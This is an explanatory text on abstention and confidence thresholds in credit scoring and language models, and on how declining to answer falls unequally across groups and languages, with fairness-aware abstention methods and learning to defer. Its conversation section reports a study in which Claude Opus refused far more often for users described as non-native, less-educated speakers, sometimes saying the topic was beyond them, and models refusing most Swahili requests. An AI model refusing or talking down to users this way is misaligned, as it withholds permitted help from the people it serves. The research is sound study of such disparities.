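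In its 2015 announcement, the CFPB reported that about 15% of Black and Hispanic consumers had no credit file, compared with 9% of white consumers. Another 13% of Black consumers, 12% of Hispanic consumers and 7% of white consumers had a file that the model could not score. In total, about 28% of Black consumers and 27% of Hispanic consumers had no score, which is 12 and 11 points higher than the 16% of white consumers without one.

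These racial figures come from the uncorrected 2010 data, and in June 2025 the bureau still planned to study how the corrected estimates differ between groups. The correction mostly moved people from "no file" to "unscored", and the total share without a score fell only from 19.3% to 18.4%. Each racial group's total share without a score may therefore be more reliable than the split between the two categories, although the correction could have affected some groups more than others.

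Scoring companies apply these rules before they calculate any confidence, so the rules are not strictly a confidence threshold. The boundary also varies by company. The bureau used one commercial model with a relatively narrow definition of a scorable file, and another model might score some of the people this one left out. But the cause is the same as for group C. A company would learn nothing about a person with an empty file from millions more files on other borrowers, but it might learn something from a new source of information about that person.

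### One threshold for many languages

Language models provide more direct evidence, because developers do set confidence thresholds on them. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied commercial models that return a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. They gave three of these models the same 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages. The models picked the user's intent from 59 options, and any answer with a probability below 0.9 went to a person.

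| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage, Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage, Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Correct but deferred, English | 22% | 16% | 13% |
| Correct but deferred, Swahili | 32% | 33% | 24% |

English had the highest coverage of all 51 languages on every model. The models are less accurate in most other languages, which by itself would justify more abstention, so Yao and colleagues looked separately at requests that a model classified correctly in both English and the other language. The English version still cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average. On gpt-6-luna, a standard measure of calibration did not detect any difference between English and the other languages, so a developer who checked only calibration would have missed the gap.

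Choosing a separate threshold for each language did not remove the gap in coverage. With every language's threshold set to allow 5% errors among the answered requests, English still had 17 to 19 percentage points more coverage than the average of the other languages. Confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones better in English, so its threshold keeps more of the right ones.

Translating each request into English before classifying it cut the gap at the 0.9 threshold on correctly answered requests to 0.8 to 1.4 points. This suggests that much of the uncertainty about the requests came from their language rather than their content. However, English still had a lead at the 5% error target. The requests were originally written in English, which might have favoured it, but the gap was larger, at 25 to 33 points, on requests that native speakers of 16 African languages wrote and people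 then translated into English.

When the models answered voice-assistant requests, they were wrong at most 8.2% of the time in any language, so the main harm from the gap was unnecessary deferral. On the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the error rate among gpt-6-luna's answers reached 29% in Urdu.

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found this second problem across a wider set of tasks. They tested 25 open models on 17 kinds of task in 14 languages. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower in the other languages than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. For each model, they then chose the threshold that gave 95% accuracy on answered cases in English and applied it to the other languages.

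| | Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 95% |
| Tamil, English threshold | 80% | 90% |
| Tamil, threshold raised to restore 95% accuracy | 60% | 95% |

The coverage gap between English and Tamil is only 5 points at the shared threshold, because the models answer Tamil questions they should have abstained from. The gap is 25 points at equal accuracy. A small coverage gap can therefore mean that a group is getting unreliable answers instead of none.

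The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an overview of research on general-purpose AI, links weaker performance outside English to training data drawn mostly from Western sources. In 81 training runs, Du and colleagues found that a few thousand examples in the target language reduced large losses of accuracy, with diminishing returns beyond about 2,000. Neither more examples nor adjusting all of a model's parameters eliminated the losses. Their size depended heavily on the starting model. Eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. Calibration was easier to repair. With 500 labelled examples per language, rescaling the probabilities cut the average calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%.

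### Declining and hedging in conversation

In conversation, a language model can abstain by refusing, asking for clarification or saying that it is unsure, but it may refuse for reasons other than doubt about the answer. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports an experiment that put short descriptions of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude Opus declined to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was described as a non-native English speaker with little education, compared with 3.61% when it had no description. In some responses, it said that the topic was outside the user's experience, though it answered the same questions correctly for other users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase.

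Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and the descriptions were mostly artificial and somewhat stereotyped. Later results by language are mixed. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages and recorded how often four commercial models explicitly refused open-ended questions. GPT-4o refused 2% in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. The three newer models refused at most 0.25% in any language, and they were also among the models whose accuracy fell least outside English. Across all 14 models tested on the fixed-choice questions, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

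Some recent models still refuse far more often in one language than in another. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests for bias in requests that would shift power, found that nemotron-3.5-lightning refused 86% of Swahili requests and 8% of English ones, while nova-2-lite refused 48% and 18%. *PowerBench* excluded both models' Swahili responses from its analysis as unusable, so these refusals look more like a failure to handle Swahili than like caution.

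The wording of a prompt can reverse the direction of a gap between groups. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested models on mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, some of which had no solution. When the prompt said that a problem might be unsolvable, the multilingual models gave up on solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English. Without that hint, two Qwen3 models gave up on them less often in Greek than in English.

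Hedging is a weaker signal than refusal. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions and found no hedge in 75% of the wrong answers. Using hedges to tell wrong answers from right ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. So if one group of users gets more hedged answers, those answers may not be much less reliable. In a separate test on medical questions, the models gave answers about 45% longer to users who claimed to be patients, physicians or researchers than to anonymous users, and they kept safety warnings for the supposed experts.

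Hedging can also depend on whom a question is about. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) asked seven models about the human rights of different groups, where the expected answer was full endorsement, and in four of them the rate of hedging varied significantly with the group named. Hedges are even harder to compare across languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) points out that expressions of doubt are more common in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese reader may discount a hedge that an English reader would take seriously.

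Research on dialect and fluency has mostly examined the answers models give, not how often they decline to answer. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models give simpler explanations to questions in African American English, and Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found lower-quality answers to less fluent English prompts across 34 open models.

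### Coverage in conformal prediction

When a paper reports equal "coverage" across groups, the groups may not get answers equally often. In conformal prediction, coverage is how often the set of possible labels contains the true one. A lender might get the set {repays} for one applicant and {repays, defaults} for another. The second set is certain to contain the true label, but it doesn't tell the lender which outcome to expect.

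Suppose the lender answers only when the set has one label, and every set has either one label or two.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One label, correct | 70 | 30 |
| One label, wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Two labels | 20 | 60 |
| Conformal coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Answer coverage | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 87.5% | 75% |

Conformal coverage is the same for both groups, but group B gets half as many answers, and those answers are less accurate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives "participation" as another name for answer coverage, which avoids confusing it with conformal coverage.

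The standard conformal guarantee also applies only to the population as a whole. Coverage, the share of people whose true outcome falls within the predicted set, can be 90% overall but 95% in a group that makes up four fifths of the population and 70% in the rest. To see how much design choices matter, Broden and colleagues built 900 versions of a model that predicts long-term unemployment from German administrative records, and compared four groups defined by gender and nationality. They found that coverage could be systematically lower for minority groups. Some choices that reduced uncertainty did not improve a group's coverage.

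Equalizing conformal coverage across groups can widen the gap in how often they get an answer. When Yao and colleagues built conformal sets separately for each language on gpt-6-luna, English's lead in single-label sets grew. Broden and colleagues cite a related finding by Cresswell and colleagues that equal coverage can increase disparities in the decisions people make from the sets. A group with less predictable outcomes needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets may make a decision-maker more cautious about its members.

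### Feigned uncertainty

The causes so far are unintentional, but Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, warn that an institution could also abstain deliberately to hide discrimination. A lender that wanted to avoid certain applicants could make its model less confident about them without changing its predictions. Instead of a refusal, those applicants would get an "uncertain" result and a slow or demanding review, which some would abandon. A regulator who counted refusals would therefore find fewer.

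An accuracy audit would not catch a model whose confidence has been suppressed for one group. In one test on loan data, Rabanser and colleagues suppressed the model's confidence for applicants under 35 who had low credit scores and wanted to borrow for home improvements. The model's underlying predictions for these applicants were still right about 94% of the time.

The proposed audit checks calibration. If a model assigns 60% confidence to its predictions about a set of people and 94% of those predictions are right, its confidence is too low. The targeted applicants made up 2% of the loan data, so the average calibration error rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 points. The audit therefore groups cases into bands by confidence and tests each band against a fixed tolerance. In the band containing the suppressed scores, the error was 11 points.

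A lender may be unwilling to hand over its model, and a dishonest lender could report false confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender commits to a model, runs it on the auditor's reference cases and proves that the resulting calibration error is within the tolerance. This took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, but up to about five and a half minutes per image for the larger vision models.

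Detection becomes unreliable when the reference cases include too few of the people the lender has targeted. A failed audit does not prove intent, because a model can also be miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat failure as a reason to investigate further.

A calibration audit also cannot detect a lender that avoids learning about a group. Suppose 60% of a group's members would repay, and the lender collects no data that distinguishes one member from another. Its model would give every member a score of 0.6, which is perfectly calibrated, and a confidence threshold of 0.7 would leave the whole group without an answer.

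## Abstention rules designed to treat groups alike

If a confidence threshold produces gaps between groups, a lender can build a fairness goal into the abstention rule itself. Researchers have proposed several methods, which differ in what they make equal, whether the lender must know each applicant's group, and how much they reduce coverage or accuracy.

### Equal approval rates

Schreuder and Chzhen start from a lender that fixes a coverage $\alpha_g$ for each group $g$ and wants the same approval rate $c$ among the answered applicants of every group. Of all the rules that meet both conditions, they look for the one with the fewest mistakes:

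$$\min\ P(\hat Y\ne Y\mid\text{answered})\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{answered}\mid G=g)=\alpha_g,\quad P(\hat Y=1\mid\text{answered},G=g)=c\ \text{ for every } g.$$

The lender leaves $c$ open, so the rule can use whichever common rate gives the lowest error.

For any given $c$, the solution is simple. With 100 applicants in a group, a coverage of 80% and a $c$ of 0.5, the rule must approve 40 people and refuse 40. If the scores are true probabilities, it makes the fewest mistakes by approving the 40 applicants with the highest scores, refusing the 40 with the lowest and abstaining on the 20 in between. The lender can then compare different values of $c$ and keep the best.

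Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups have these scores:

| Score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Group B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The next table compares the best rule with and without the requirement of equal approval rates.

| Coverage in each group | Lowest error rate | Outcome gap at that error rate | Lowest error rate with equal approval rates |
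|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | 20 points | 24% |
| 80% | 17.5% | 0 to 50 points | 17.5% |
| 60% | 10% | 33 points | 15% |

At 80% coverage, the lender can equalize approval rates without losing accuracy. It has to drop 20 of the 40 applicants in each group who score 0.6 or 0.4, and the model is equally likely to be wrong about any of them. If the lender drops the 0.6s from A and the 0.4s from B, it approves half of the answered applicants in both groups. If it does the opposite, it approves 75% in A and 25% in B, with the same coverage and accuracy. A confidence threshold doesn't distinguish between these options, because scores of 0.6 and 0.4 are equally uncertain. At 60% coverage the lender no longer has this choice, and equalizing approval rates raises the error rate by five percentage points.

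Schreuder and Chzhen reach the solution through what amounts to a system of prices. In simplified form, the lender gives itself a credit $\lambda_g$ for each answer in group $g$ and pays a charge $\gamma_g$ for each approval there. The charge is negative in a group whose approval rate has to rise. For an applicant with score $p$, approving then costs $1-p+\gamma_g-\lambda_g$, refusing costs $p-\lambda_g$, and abstaining costs nothing. Abstaining is cheapest when

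$$\lambda_g<p<1+\gamma_g-\lambda_g.$$

This strip of scores is centred at $(1+\gamma_g)/2$, where approving and refusing have equal expected loss once the charge is included. Without the charge, the strip runs from $\lambda_g$ to $1-\lambda_g$, which is Chow's rule with $d=\lambda_g$. The charge moves the strip up in group A and down in group B, so its position and width can both differ between groups.

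Schreuder and Chzhen find the multipliers for the coverage and approval-rate constraints by solving a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Standard software solves it in a tiny fraction of the time needed to train the model. The program needs people's scores and groups but not their repayment records, because coverage and approval rates do not depend on who repays. It therefore works with any existing model, even a bad one. Equal approval rates are not evidence that the model selects people well, since random scores would also produce them.

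Their guarantee is loose. For two groups at 80% coverage, the formula requires about 460,000 unlabelled people per group to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that each group's approval rate is within five points of the overall rate. In practice, far fewer were enough. On the Adult census data, they trained a model on 60% of the records, used another 20% (about 9,000 people) to set the rule's parameters, and tested the rule on the rest. They repeated this 20 times, with target coverages from 80% to 99%. The rule met its coverage targets and gave men and women similar rates of favourable predictions. With moderate abstention, it was at least as accurate for each sex as the original model, which made a prediction for every case.

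On the German credit data, abstaining on 1% of cases was enough to keep the original accuracy while narrowing the outcome gap considerably, though results varied more because the dataset has only 1,000 people. Random forests often give many people the same score, so no cut-off can separate them, and the rule missed some of its coverage targets as a result. Adding random noise of at most 0.001 to each score fixed this with little effect on accuracy.

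Schreuder and Chzhen describe this as a way to bypass the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but they compare a fair model that abstains with an unconstrained model that answers everyone. At equal coverage, the fair model can still be less accurate, as in the 60% row above. Their results show that abstention can close the outcome gap among answered cases when the rule is designed to close it. In Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments, models abstained only because of uncertainty, and methods that never abstained did best on five of the six fairness measures reported.

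Equal coverage is also needed to close the gap among all applicants. Schreuder and Chzhen suggest that a lender could choose lower coverage for a disadvantaged group so that people review more of its cases, but a smaller share of that group would then be approved automatically.

### Errors that fall in every group

Other methods leave approval rates alone and try to ensure that abstaining helps every group. Lee and colleagues (2021) did this for classification with a condition called *sufficiency*. A neural network turns an applicant's file $X$ into a list of internal features $\Phi(X)$, its representation, and bases its prediction on that. The representation is sufficient if a person's group says nothing more about the outcome once the representation is known:

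$$Y\perp G\mid\Phi(X).$$

Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, extended the idea to regression, where a model predicts a number such as a patient's medical expenses. The model predicts the mean outcome for people with a given representation and abstains when the variance $v(\Phi)$ of their outcomes exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Under sufficiency, that mean and variance are correct for every group, so the mean squared error of group $g$ is

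$$E[\,v(\Phi)\mid v(\Phi)\le\tau,\ G=g\,].$$

Lowering $\tau$ removes the largest values from this average, so the error falls in every group. For the same reason, calibration within each group prevents accuracy from falling in classification.

The gap between groups can still grow. Suppose half of group A has a variance of 1, half of group B has a variance of 5, and everyone else has a variance of 9. The average error is 5 for group A and 7 for group B. If the model abstains on everyone with a variance of 9, the averages fall to 1 and 5, and the gap doubles from 2 to 4.

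Shah and colleagues used a simulation to show what can go wrong without sufficiency. As one feature rises, outcomes become noisier in the majority group, which makes up 90% of the population, but less noisy in the minority. The pooled variance mostly reflects the majority, so the model keeps making predictions for people with low values of the feature, including the minority members whose outcomes are hardest to predict. The minority's error therefore rises as coverage falls. When the researchers left this feature out of the uncertainty estimate, error fell in both groups as coverage fell, though overall error was slightly higher.

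They found a similar pattern in real data on the medical expenses of 662 women and 338 men. As a standard model abstained more, its error fell for women and rose for men.

The remedy adds a penalty during training. The method fits a separate predictor for each group on top of the shared representation, then compares the performance of each person's own group's predictor with that of a randomly chosen group's predictor. If the representation is sufficient, the swap makes no difference and the penalty is zero. A second version requires only that the mean and variance match across groups. Both versions need group labels for training but not for new cases.

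The table gives the area under each group's error-coverage curve, where lower is better. The task in the second dataset is to predict violent crime rates in US communities, and its smaller group consists of communities where at least 20% of residents are Black.

| Dataset and method | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses, standard | 0.0129 | 0.0175 | 0.0079 |
| Medical expenses, matched mean and variance | 0.0087 | 0.0120 | 0.0051 |
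| Crime, standard | 0.0040 | 0.0345 | 0.0309 |
| Crime, sufficiency penalty | 0.0045 | 0.0296 | 0.0298 |

On medical expenses, both groups gained. On crime, the smaller group gained and the larger one lost slightly, but the smaller group's figure was still more than six times the larger group's. The evidence is also limited, because these are averages of five runs and the change in the medical-expenses gap is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the standard model.

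A designer can also require that abstaining not make predictions less accurate for any group than they were at full coverage. This holds if the error rate among each group's dropped cases is at least as high as the group's original error rate. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* describes related algorithms by Yin and colleagues (2024), which learn abstention regions that are balanced across groups.

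### Answers that mean the same in each group

A lender might instead want an approval to imply the same chance of repayment in every group. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, require the share of approved applicants who repay to be equal across groups, and likewise the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. They point out that using one threshold for everyone generally violates this condition, even when the scores are true probabilities.

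The earlier example shows why. At full coverage, the lender approves everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.9. Group A has twice as many applicants at 0.9 as group B, so approvals are right 80% of the time in A and 75% in B. If the lender abstains at 0.6 and 0.4, every approved applicant has a score of 0.9 and every refused one a score of 0.1, so approvals and refusals are each right 90% of the time in both groups. Coverage is 60% in each group. But this rule also widens the outcome gap from 20 points to 33.

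Benger and Ligett credit Canetti and colleagues (2019) with using abstention for this purpose, and derive a method that meets the condition without abstaining. The method requires each applicant's group and a calibrated score, decides some cases partly at random, and cannot in general satisfy equalized odds.

### Many overlapping groups

A woman of 30 belongs to the groups of women, people under 35, and women under 35. If each group has its own threshold, the lender must decide which one applies to her. Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, avoid this by improving the scores first and deriving the abstentions from them. They require a score $h$ that is calibrated overall and *multiaccurate*, which means that for every group $g$ in a chosen collection,

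$$\big|E[\,\mathbf 1\{X\in g\}\,(Y-h(X))\,]\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

The groups can overlap in any way, but it must be possible to tell from the model's inputs who belongs to each one. The condition is weaker for small groups because the average is taken over the whole population. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, scores can be off by an average of 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, and by 50 percentage points for a group that makes up 2%.

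Casacuberta and Kanade prove that such a score can yield a classifier that is accurate when it answers and that abstains in each group about as rarely as the best rule from a chosen comparison class. This limits needless abstention but does not equalize coverage across groups. If a group's files contain so little information that even the best rule abstains on most of the group's members, the new classifier may do the same under the guarantee.

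A stricter condition, *multicalibration*, requires the scores to be calibrated within every group. It takes much more computation, since the number of times the algorithm must call a learning routine grows with $1/\varepsilon^6$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, that is on the order of a million calls instead of a hundred. But it lets a lender change its costs without retraining the model. If a wrongful approval costs 1, a wrongful refusal 0.5 and an abstention 0.2, the lender should abstain on scores between 0.4 and 0.8. If the cost of a wrongful refusal later rises to 1, the abstention zone becomes 0.2 to 0.8. Casacuberta and Kanade prove that the zone is always a single interval. Their work is mainly theoretical, and they tested the algorithms on synthetic data.

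*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* introduces the Fair Bayesian classifier, which checks every subgroup that the recorded features can define. It first sorts people with identical records into cells. For each cell, it tests whether a new sample of the same size could plausibly have all positive or all negative outcomes, and it abstains if neither is plausible.

One such cell in COMPAS holds 126 men with the same type of charge and similar histories, 45% of whom reoffended. Three standard models predicted that none of them would. The Fair Bayesian classifier gives no answer for this cell. In a cell of six people with three positive outcomes, the data are too few to rule out either answer, so the classifier gives one that fits the evidence from broader groups.

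The test is meant to protect minorities. A confidence threshold tends to abstain on small groups because there is little evidence about them, and in the Adult data 37% of non-white people are in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. But the test can treat cells with the same repayment rate differently. At the significance level used for Adult, the classifier could approve a cell in which 19 of 20 people repay, yet it would abstain on one in which 950 of 1,000 repay, because a new sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include some defaulters. An ordinary confidence threshold of 0.9 would approve both.

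| Dataset | Share with no answer | Accuracy on answered cases | Best standard model on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 50.4% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| COMPAS | 9.6% | 77.6% | 68.7% |
| Bank Marketing | 11.3% | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The classifier abstains on half of the people in Adult, all of whom fall in just 63 cells, partly because the test is strict for large cells. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because the classifier was tested on the same records it learned from. Its advantage is largest on COMPAS, where cells average fewer than four people and the classifier can come close to memorizing outcomes. The standard models were also trained on about 80% of the records they were tested on, but their training makes them less likely to fit such small groups.

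### The same limit on errors for every group

A designer may prefer to guarantee that no group's error rate exceeds a fixed limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* does this by using labelled data to choose a separate confidence threshold for each group. It uses the number of mistakes observed at each candidate threshold to compute an upper bound on the group's true error rate, then selects the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit. If a group has too little data, the method uses a broader group's threshold instead.

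The groups here are subject areas and difficulty levels, not groups of people. Three small open models answered school science questions under a 10% error limit, with 500 random splits of the data.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Splits over the limit, one threshold | Splits over the limit, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 48% | 11% | 0% |
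| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29% | 8% | 9% | 3% |

Group thresholds kept errors down mostly because the models answered fewer questions. A single threshold protected the worst group almost equally well when the researchers tightened it until the models answered the same share of questions. With Llama, the worst group exceeded the limit in 2.0% of splits under the single threshold and 2.2% under the group thresholds. However, the researchers had to specify that share for the single threshold, whereas the grouped method determined it from the labelled data.

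Separate thresholds are more useful when the mix of cases changes. In one test, the researchers chose thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. Qwen's overall error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of splits with one threshold and in none with a separate threshold for each difficulty level. A lender could face the same problem if more of its applicants started coming from a group whose outcomes its model predicts poorly.

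Small groups are hard to protect this way. To certify a 10% limit for five groups at once with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 44 answered cases from a group, even if the model gets all of them right. With 100 groups, it needs 73.

The paper's ethics statement warns that the method does not control coverage, meaning how often each group gets an answer. Under a shared error limit, a group with a persistently high error rate will get fewer answers, so its members may receive less service. The statement recommends monitoring each group's coverage alongside its error rate.

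### Refusals that come with reasons

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* introduces IFAC, which abstains on predictions that look unfair as well as on uncertain ones. It searches the model's predictions for patterns such as "Black women in their thirties who work in management are predicted to have a low income". It keeps a pattern only if people in the same situation but from other demographic groups mostly get the opposite prediction. If a new case fits one of these patterns, IFAC compares the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, with the ten most similar people outside it. It flags the prediction if the share with the favourable outcome differs between these two sets by more than 30 percentage points.

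IFAC abstains on a flagged prediction when the model is confident and reverses it when the model is not. The researchers justify the reversals by arguing that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong. For unflagged predictions, IFAC works like an ordinary confidence threshold.

One test of IFAC used US census data to predict which people had high incomes, and compared results across groups defined by race and sex. At a target coverage of 80%, a random forest reached an accuracy of 83% with ordinary abstention and 80% with IFAC, up from 78% at full coverage. With ordinary abstention, the false negative rate fell for white men but rose for other groups, and was 40 percentage points higher for Black women than for white men. With IFAC, the largest difference between any two groups was 20 points. On criminal records from Wisconsin, IFAC was almost as accurate as ordinary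 abstention, but it reduced the gaps between groups less than it did on the census data.

For each refusal, IFAC reports the pattern and the similar people it was based on, so a reviewer can judge whether the concern is justified. The paper describes two Black women whom the model predicted to have low incomes and whose predictions IFAC flagged. Many of the white men similar to the first woman had more education and worked longer hours than she did, so a reviewer might let the prediction stand. The second woman's education and hours matched those of the similar white men, so a reviewer might overrule the model. The paper did not test how real reviewers would use these explanations.

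IFAC can reverse more of the flagged predictions and abstain on fewer. This further narrows the gap in favourable predictions but lowers accuracy, especially when coverage is high. Some people's predictions are also reversed partly because of their group, without a reviewer being involved.

### When equal coverage and equal error conflict

Sometimes no abstention rule can equalize both coverage and error between groups. Suppose half of group A's applicants have scores of 0.95 and the other half 0.7, while everyone in group B has a score of either 0.7 or 0.3. If the scores are true probabilities and the model always predicts the more likely outcome, it is wrong about 5% of the applicants who score 0.95 and 30% of everyone else.

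| Rule | Coverage, A and B | Error rate on answered cases, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 100% and 100% | 17.5% and 30% |
| Answer the surest 80% of each group | 80% and 80% | 14.4% and 30% |
| Allow at most 10% errors in each group | 62.5% and 0% | 10% and no answers |
| Withhold A's surest cases | 50% and 50% | 30% and 30% |

B's error rate is 30% no matter which of its members get an answer. If the lender answers more than half of A, it has to include some of the applicants who score 0.95, which brings A's error rate below 30%. The two groups therefore cannot have both equal error rates and equal coverage when coverage is above 50%. At or below 50%, the lender can achieve both only by withholding its most reliable answers from A, which does not help B.

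A 10% error limit protects B's members from unreliable answers but gives them no answers. Only better information about B can give its members more reliable answers without making A's less reliable.

Equal approval rates do not resolve this conflict. If half of B scores 0.7 and half scores 0.3, the model approves all of A but only half of B at full coverage. To equalize the rates, the lender would have to refuse some people who will probably repay or approve some who probably will not. By contrast, the groups in the first example of this section can each have 80% coverage, with equal error rates and equal approval rates, because their scores mirror each other.

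### The objection to using group membership

Most of these methods require each applicant's group at prediction time, either directly or through the model's inputs. But the method of Shah and colleagues, like group DRO, uses groups only in training.

One objection to these rules is that they can treat people with the same score differently. In the first example at 80% coverage, an applicant from B with a score of 0.6 is approved, while an applicant from A with the same score gets no answer, even though both have a 60% chance of repaying. The applicant from A can fairly complain of being treated worse because of group membership, and anti-discrimination law may support the complaint. Many lenders also do not know their applicants' race.

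One reply is that a group-blind rule often cannot achieve the goal. Benger and Ligett note that a single threshold typically equalizes neither approval rates nor error rates unless the scores already have the required property. In the example, a group-blind rule that assigns the more likely label to everyone it answers could equalize approval rates only by giving them all the same answer or by answering only those who score 0.6 or 0.4, the cases where it is most often wrong.

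Leaving group membership out of the model also does not guarantee equal treatment, because other information may reveal it, as in the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied. If the scores are miscalibrated for one group, a rule that ignores group membership treats equally reliable people differently. Using group membership to correct the scores would remove that difference. The objection is therefore strongest when scores are calibrated within each group and the lender adjusts its rule only to equalize outcomes.

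Even then, abstention can make the unequal treatment less severe. To equalize approval rates at full coverage in the example, the lender would have to refuse half of A's applicants who score 0.6 while approving everyone in B with that score. At 80% coverage, applicants from different groups with the same score never get opposite automatic answers, though one may get an automatic answer while the other gets a review. How much that matters to an applicant depends on how long the review takes and what the loan officer decides.

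## What happens to the cases the model passes on

A lender eventually has to decide every application, including those the model defers to a loan officer. The approval rate among the applications the model decides therefore covers only part of each group. The officers' decisions on the rest can make the overall gap in approval rates between groups smaller or larger than the gap in the model's decisions.

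### The final approval rate

Let $a$ be the share of a group that the model defers, $p'$ the approval rate among the members it answers, and $h$ the share of deferred cases that reviewers approve. The group's final approval rate is

$$(1-a)\,p'+a\,h.$$

In the loan example where group B's uncertain cases are evenly split, the model decides 70 of B's 100 applications and approves 10. B's final approval rate is therefore 10% plus one percentage point for each of the other 30 applications that reviewers approve. The model decides 80 of group A's 100 applications and approves 40. If reviewers approve half of the other 20, A's final approval rate is 50%.

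| Share of B's deferred cases that reviewers approve | B's final approval rate | Final outcome gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 34 points |
| 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 80% | 34% | 16 points |

If the lender instead treats every non-answer in both groups as a refusal, A ends at 40% and B at 10%, a gap of 30 points. The gap among answered cases is 35.7 points in all four situations, so it can't be used to tell which one applies.

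The full-coverage approval rate $p$ has the same form, with $q$, the share of deferred cases that the model would have approved, in place of $h$. Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of deferral:

$$\text{final rate}-p=a\,(h-q).$$

Deferral raises a group's approval rate only if reviewers approve more of the deferred cases than the model would have. The model would have approved half of B's deferred cases, so the middle row has the same 25-point gap as full coverage. Even if reviewers approved all 30 of B's deferred applicants, B would end at 40%, still ten points below A.

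Deferral lowers the final error rate only if reviewers make fewer errors on the deferred cases than the model would have. If the model defers a share $a$ of cases and would have been wrong about a share $r$ of them, and reviewers are wrong about a share $e_h$ of them, deferral changes the final error rate by $a(e_h-r)$. Suppose the model defers 20% of cases and would have got 45% of them wrong. Reviewers who are wrong 35% of the time lower the final error rate by two percentage points, while reviewers who are wrong half the time raise it by one. Selective accuracy is the same whichever reviewers are used, because it covers only the cases the model decides.

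### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold takes no account of who will review the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed *learning to defer*, which trains the model to minimize the errors of the whole system. The training objective is to minimize the total

$$\sum_{\text{answered cases}} L_{\text{model}}+\sum_{\text{deferred cases}} L_{\text{reviewer}},$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ and $L_{\text{reviewer}}$ are the losses from the model's and the reviewer's predictions on a case. Chow's rule has a fixed penalty where this formula has the reviewer's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches coincide, given suitable penalties, when the reviewer's loss is the same on every case.

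Chow's rule and learned deferral differ when reviewers are better at some cases than others. Suppose the model would be wrong on 40% of the uncertain applicants in both groups, while reviewers would be wrong on 25% of those in A and 45% of those in B. Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.3 defers both sets. A model that has learned to defer sends A's uncertain applicants to the reviewers and answers B's itself. This produces the fewest errors, but it leaves B's uncertain applicants without human review and with automatic answers that are wrong 40% of the time.

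To control such differences, Madras and colleagues added a penalty for the system's error gap, which is the average of the between-group differences in false positive and false negative rates. (They call this "disparate impact", but it is not the outcome ratio.) They tested the method on COMPAS, with groups defined by race, and on health insurance records, with groups defined by age. They simulated the reviewers with neural networks that had information the model lacked. On COMPAS, the simulated reviewer was told who had gone on to commit a violent offence, which gave it the correct answer for those people. Its error rate was 24%, compared with 29% for a model without deferral.

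With an accurate reviewer that ignored fairness, learning to defer gave better combinations of accuracy and error gap than abstaining without taking the reviewer into account. With a strongly biased reviewer, the model deferred at different rates in the two groups to offset the bias. In a third test, the reviewer had 30% of its answers reversed for one subgroup (younger defendants in COMPAS and men in the health data). The model then deferred fewer cases from that subgroup, and the best combined systems were more accurate than either the model or the reviewer alone. The systems that were most accurate overall were also the most accurate for the worst-served of four subgroups.

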